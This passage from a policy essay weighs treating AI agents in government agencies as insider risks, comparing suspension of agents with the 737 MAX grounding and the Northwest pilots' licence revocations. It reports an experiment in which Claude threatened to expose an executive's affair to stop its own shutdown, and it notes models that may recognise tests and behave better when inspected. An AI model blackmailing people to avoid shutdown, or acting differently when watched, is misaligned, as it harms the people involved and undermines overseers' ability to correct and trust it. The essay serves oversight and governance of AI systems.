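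The threat of removal might even provoke bad behaviour. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail, although it later reported a rate near zero for a newer Claude model. Whatever the benefits agent's rate, staff can keep suspension plans out of any mailbox or file it can read as a simple precaution.

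**Investigators can replay an episode with an AI agent.** They can rerun it hundreds of times with one thing changed, which is impossible with a human analyst. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel military college, adds that researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. One Anthropic method translates some of that activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that two Claude models internally represented their situation as a test more often than their written answers indicated.

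Procedures made for people only partly fit AI systems, but a second source of evidence, such as a model's internal activity, is valuable when a subject can perform well on the first. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests. Graves argues that an institution will find it hard to defend choosing not to inspect a trusted system when it could have. Only the developer can examine a hosted model's internal activity, so the agency needs a contract term that covers this examination.

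**Staff can alter the system.** An adjudicator has to guess whether a person has really changed, but staff can change an agent in an afternoon and test the result, which makes it easier to justify restoring the agent. An approval can go out of date just as quickly, because staff can change the agent again. Martin and Mercer use the term "prompt-rot" for the effect of well-meaning developers repeatedly adjusting a system's instructions, and compare the result to an employee who becomes disaffected. Graves wants agencies to recheck models periodically, as they do cleared staff.

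Repairing the agent also doesn't correct its past work. As Graves points out, a company can patch a model but can't recall an intelligence estimate that the model helped shape.

An analyst is the same person after she changes her name or her job, but whether a retrained model is still the same model depends on how officials define "the same model". They therefore have to include that definition in the order itself.

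### Arguments for treating agents as insiders

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that US agencies should extend their insider-risk programmes to AI models. These agencies commonly define insider risk as the risk that someone with authorised access will harm national security, intentionally or not. Apollo argues that AI models can now have such access and cause such harm. Some run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Apollo therefore considers the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff.

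Most insider-threat rules define an insider as a person or personnel, so an agency's programme may not cover AI. Apollo wants the government to define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, monitor models throughout their use, and establish protocols for containment, revocation and formal review. Apollo doesn't write those protocols itself.

The gap between procedures made for people and AI systems may be narrowing. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes an updated CISA guide that is still aimed at security and human resources staff.

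Apollo's argument about harm is convincing, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But its evidence about how models behave comes mostly from experiments, and it accepts that models may not act the same way in real use. Similar risks may also need different remedies. Investigators can check a suspected spy's bank account, as they eventually did with Aldrich Ames, but an AI agent doesn't have one.

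Graves makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. She treats a wrong answer as an accuracy problem and a break-in through a software flaw as a cybersecurity problem. An AI system becomes a counterintelligence problem only when it has trusted access, has some discretion, has enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and is hard to inspect internally. By that test, a double payment by the benefits agent is an ordinary fault, but a pattern of false case notes could be a counterintelligence problem.

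Her argument is strongest for intelligence agencies. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would have AI "co-workers" within the next couple of years that help draft key judgments. Graves proposes that a cleared counterintelligence officer inside the agency should track which data each AI agent has used and which reports it has influenced. This record would be useful even if nobody suspected the agent, because officials would know which reports to reopen if a fault was later found.

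### Arguments against treating software as staff

Talking about AI agents as employees may make people less careful. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that a colleague named Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member named Alex-3 had.

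BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an article on a study by Matthew Kropp, Julie Bedard, Megan Hsu and Lisa Krayer. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

Krass is more cautious, reporting that most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The clear effect was among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees". Among them, those who believed they were checking Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who believed it was a tool's. An effect that shows up mainly in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, and organisations that give their software job titles may differ from others in many ways. The managers were also checking documents, not supervising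 agents that could make payments.

One manager said in an interview that his organisation has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. If staff at the benefits agency asked the same question about their agent, everyone could forget who gave it access to medical files. Martin and Mercer note that nobody has settled whether an AI could be accountable in any meaningful sense, or who should be accountable instead. A review panel should therefore never accept "the agent made a mistake" as a complete finding, and should also name the official who approved the permission the agent misused.

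Kropp objects only to some uses of the comparison. He told Fortune (2026) that he wasn't advising companies to keep AI off their organisation charts, but that they need to define its role clearly and keep people accountable for their own mistakes. An agency can apply insider controls to an AI agent without calling it a colleague.

### An aircraft and a pilot

Governments also have long experience of taking unsafe products out of service. Aviation allows a direct comparison between products and people, because the FAA regulates both. One rule, eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, covers suspending and revoking certificates for aircraft designs and for pilots.

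In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Two days later the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The next day President Trump called for an emergency order to ground it and the FAA issued one, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). By then Canada and about 40 other countries had barred the plane, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports.

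The FAA grounded the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 before it knew what had caused the two crashes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited wreckage and satellite data that showed "some similarities" between the crashes. Both aircraft were 737-8s, but the FAA included the 737-9 because the two models had nearly identical designs. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, Boeing could still fly test aircraft, and airlines could move empty planes to storage or repair.

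The ban lasted 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened before it ended:

- Investigators identified seven safety issues.
- Boeing redesigned the flight-control software to use two computers at once, and the FAA tested how it would fail and audited how Boeing had written it.
- Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, and the FAA and Boeing flew the changed aircraft.
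- Regulators from the United States, Brazil, Canada and Europe tried out the new training on pilots with varied experience.
- The public commented on the design changes and the training.
- Experts who had played no part in the original certification, some of them from NASA and the Air Force, reviewed the repairs.

Even then, existing aircraft couldn't carry passengers again until their operators had made the repairs, done the maintenance and trained the pilots. Flying magazine reported that victims' families still criticised the FAA's review and the regulator's alleged closeness to Boeing. Outside reviewers help with concerns about closeness, but an agency also has to convince the people its system harmed.

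The FAA took a very different approach with two Northwest Airlines pilots, revoking their licences without suspending them first. On October 21, 2009, the pilots flew 150 miles past Minneapolis with 144 passengers, after 91 minutes without radio contact. They told investigators that they had been using their laptops and had lost track of time. According to MPR News' *FAA revokes licenses of wayward Northwest pilots* (2009), the airline suspended them during the investigations. The FAA revoked their licences six days after the flight. They later dropped their appeal under a deal that let them apply for new licences from August 29, 2010 (MPR News' *FAA makes a deal with NWA Flight 188 pilots* (2010)).

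| | Boeing 737 MAX | Northwest pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The FAA's acting head, after the President called for an order | The airline suspended them; the FAA revoked their licences |
| Evidence | Similarities between two crashes, with no known cause | The pilots' own account and the loss of radio contact |
| Who was affected | Every US operator of the aircraft, and anyone flying one in the United States | Two people |
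| What return required | A redesign, tests, outside review, repairs and training | An application for a new licence |
| Time out of service | 20 months | About 10 months before they could apply |
| Challenge | A federal appeals court, within 60 days | The NTSB, within 10 days |

A pilot's livelihood is at stake, so his case has tight deadlines. Under current rules, a pilot who receives an emergency order has two days to dispute that there is an emergency, and the NTSB must rule within five. The hearing on the order itself must finish within 30 days unless he agrees to wait (NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*). In an ordinary case, an appeal postpones the suspension (NTSB's *How to file an Appeal*). An agency shouldn't copy this rule for AI systems, because a developer could then keep a faulty agent running by appealing. The 737 MAX grounding had no end date and continued until the FAA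 lifted it.

The Fable 5 order also restricted a whole product. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it in a letter. That order was not published, but the FAA published its order within days, set out the evidence and the agency's legal powers, and explained how to challenge the order in court.

### When an AI incident resembles each case

An AI incident resembles the 737 MAX case when the likely cause is something that many instances share, such as the model version or a standard instruction. If two agencies see the same fault in unrelated services, they have the kind of evidence the FAA had and should withdraw the relevant permission from every system that uses the model, even if nobody can explain the fault yet. Agencies shouldn't wait for a second failure if the first is serious. The two crashes were more than four months apart, but another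 instance of an agent could repeat a fault within seconds.

The Northwest pilots' case is a closer comparison when the cause is confined to one instance, such as a corrupted note in its stored memory. Staff can end that instance and delete the note while other instances keep working. The comparison is still limited, because any instance that loaded the same note would probably make the same mistake, while most other pilots would have put their laptops away. The closest match to the pilots is the caseworker who told the agent to approve her friend's claim. She needs a hearing, while the agent may need only a new limit on what caseworkers can tell it to do.

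Most faults in an agent will therefore call for something like grounding an aircraft. But product safety procedures don't allow for a product that behaves better when it detects an inspection, as an agent might. When the agency gathers evidence, it should also borrow from counterintelligence, where investigators have to consider that subjects may be behaving differently because they are being watched.

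The suspension of an AI model may also end differently from the grounding of an aircraft. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, so the 737 MAX was worth repairing even though it took 20 months. A developer may replace a model before a review that long is finished, and the agency would then have to decide about a version that nobody has investigated.
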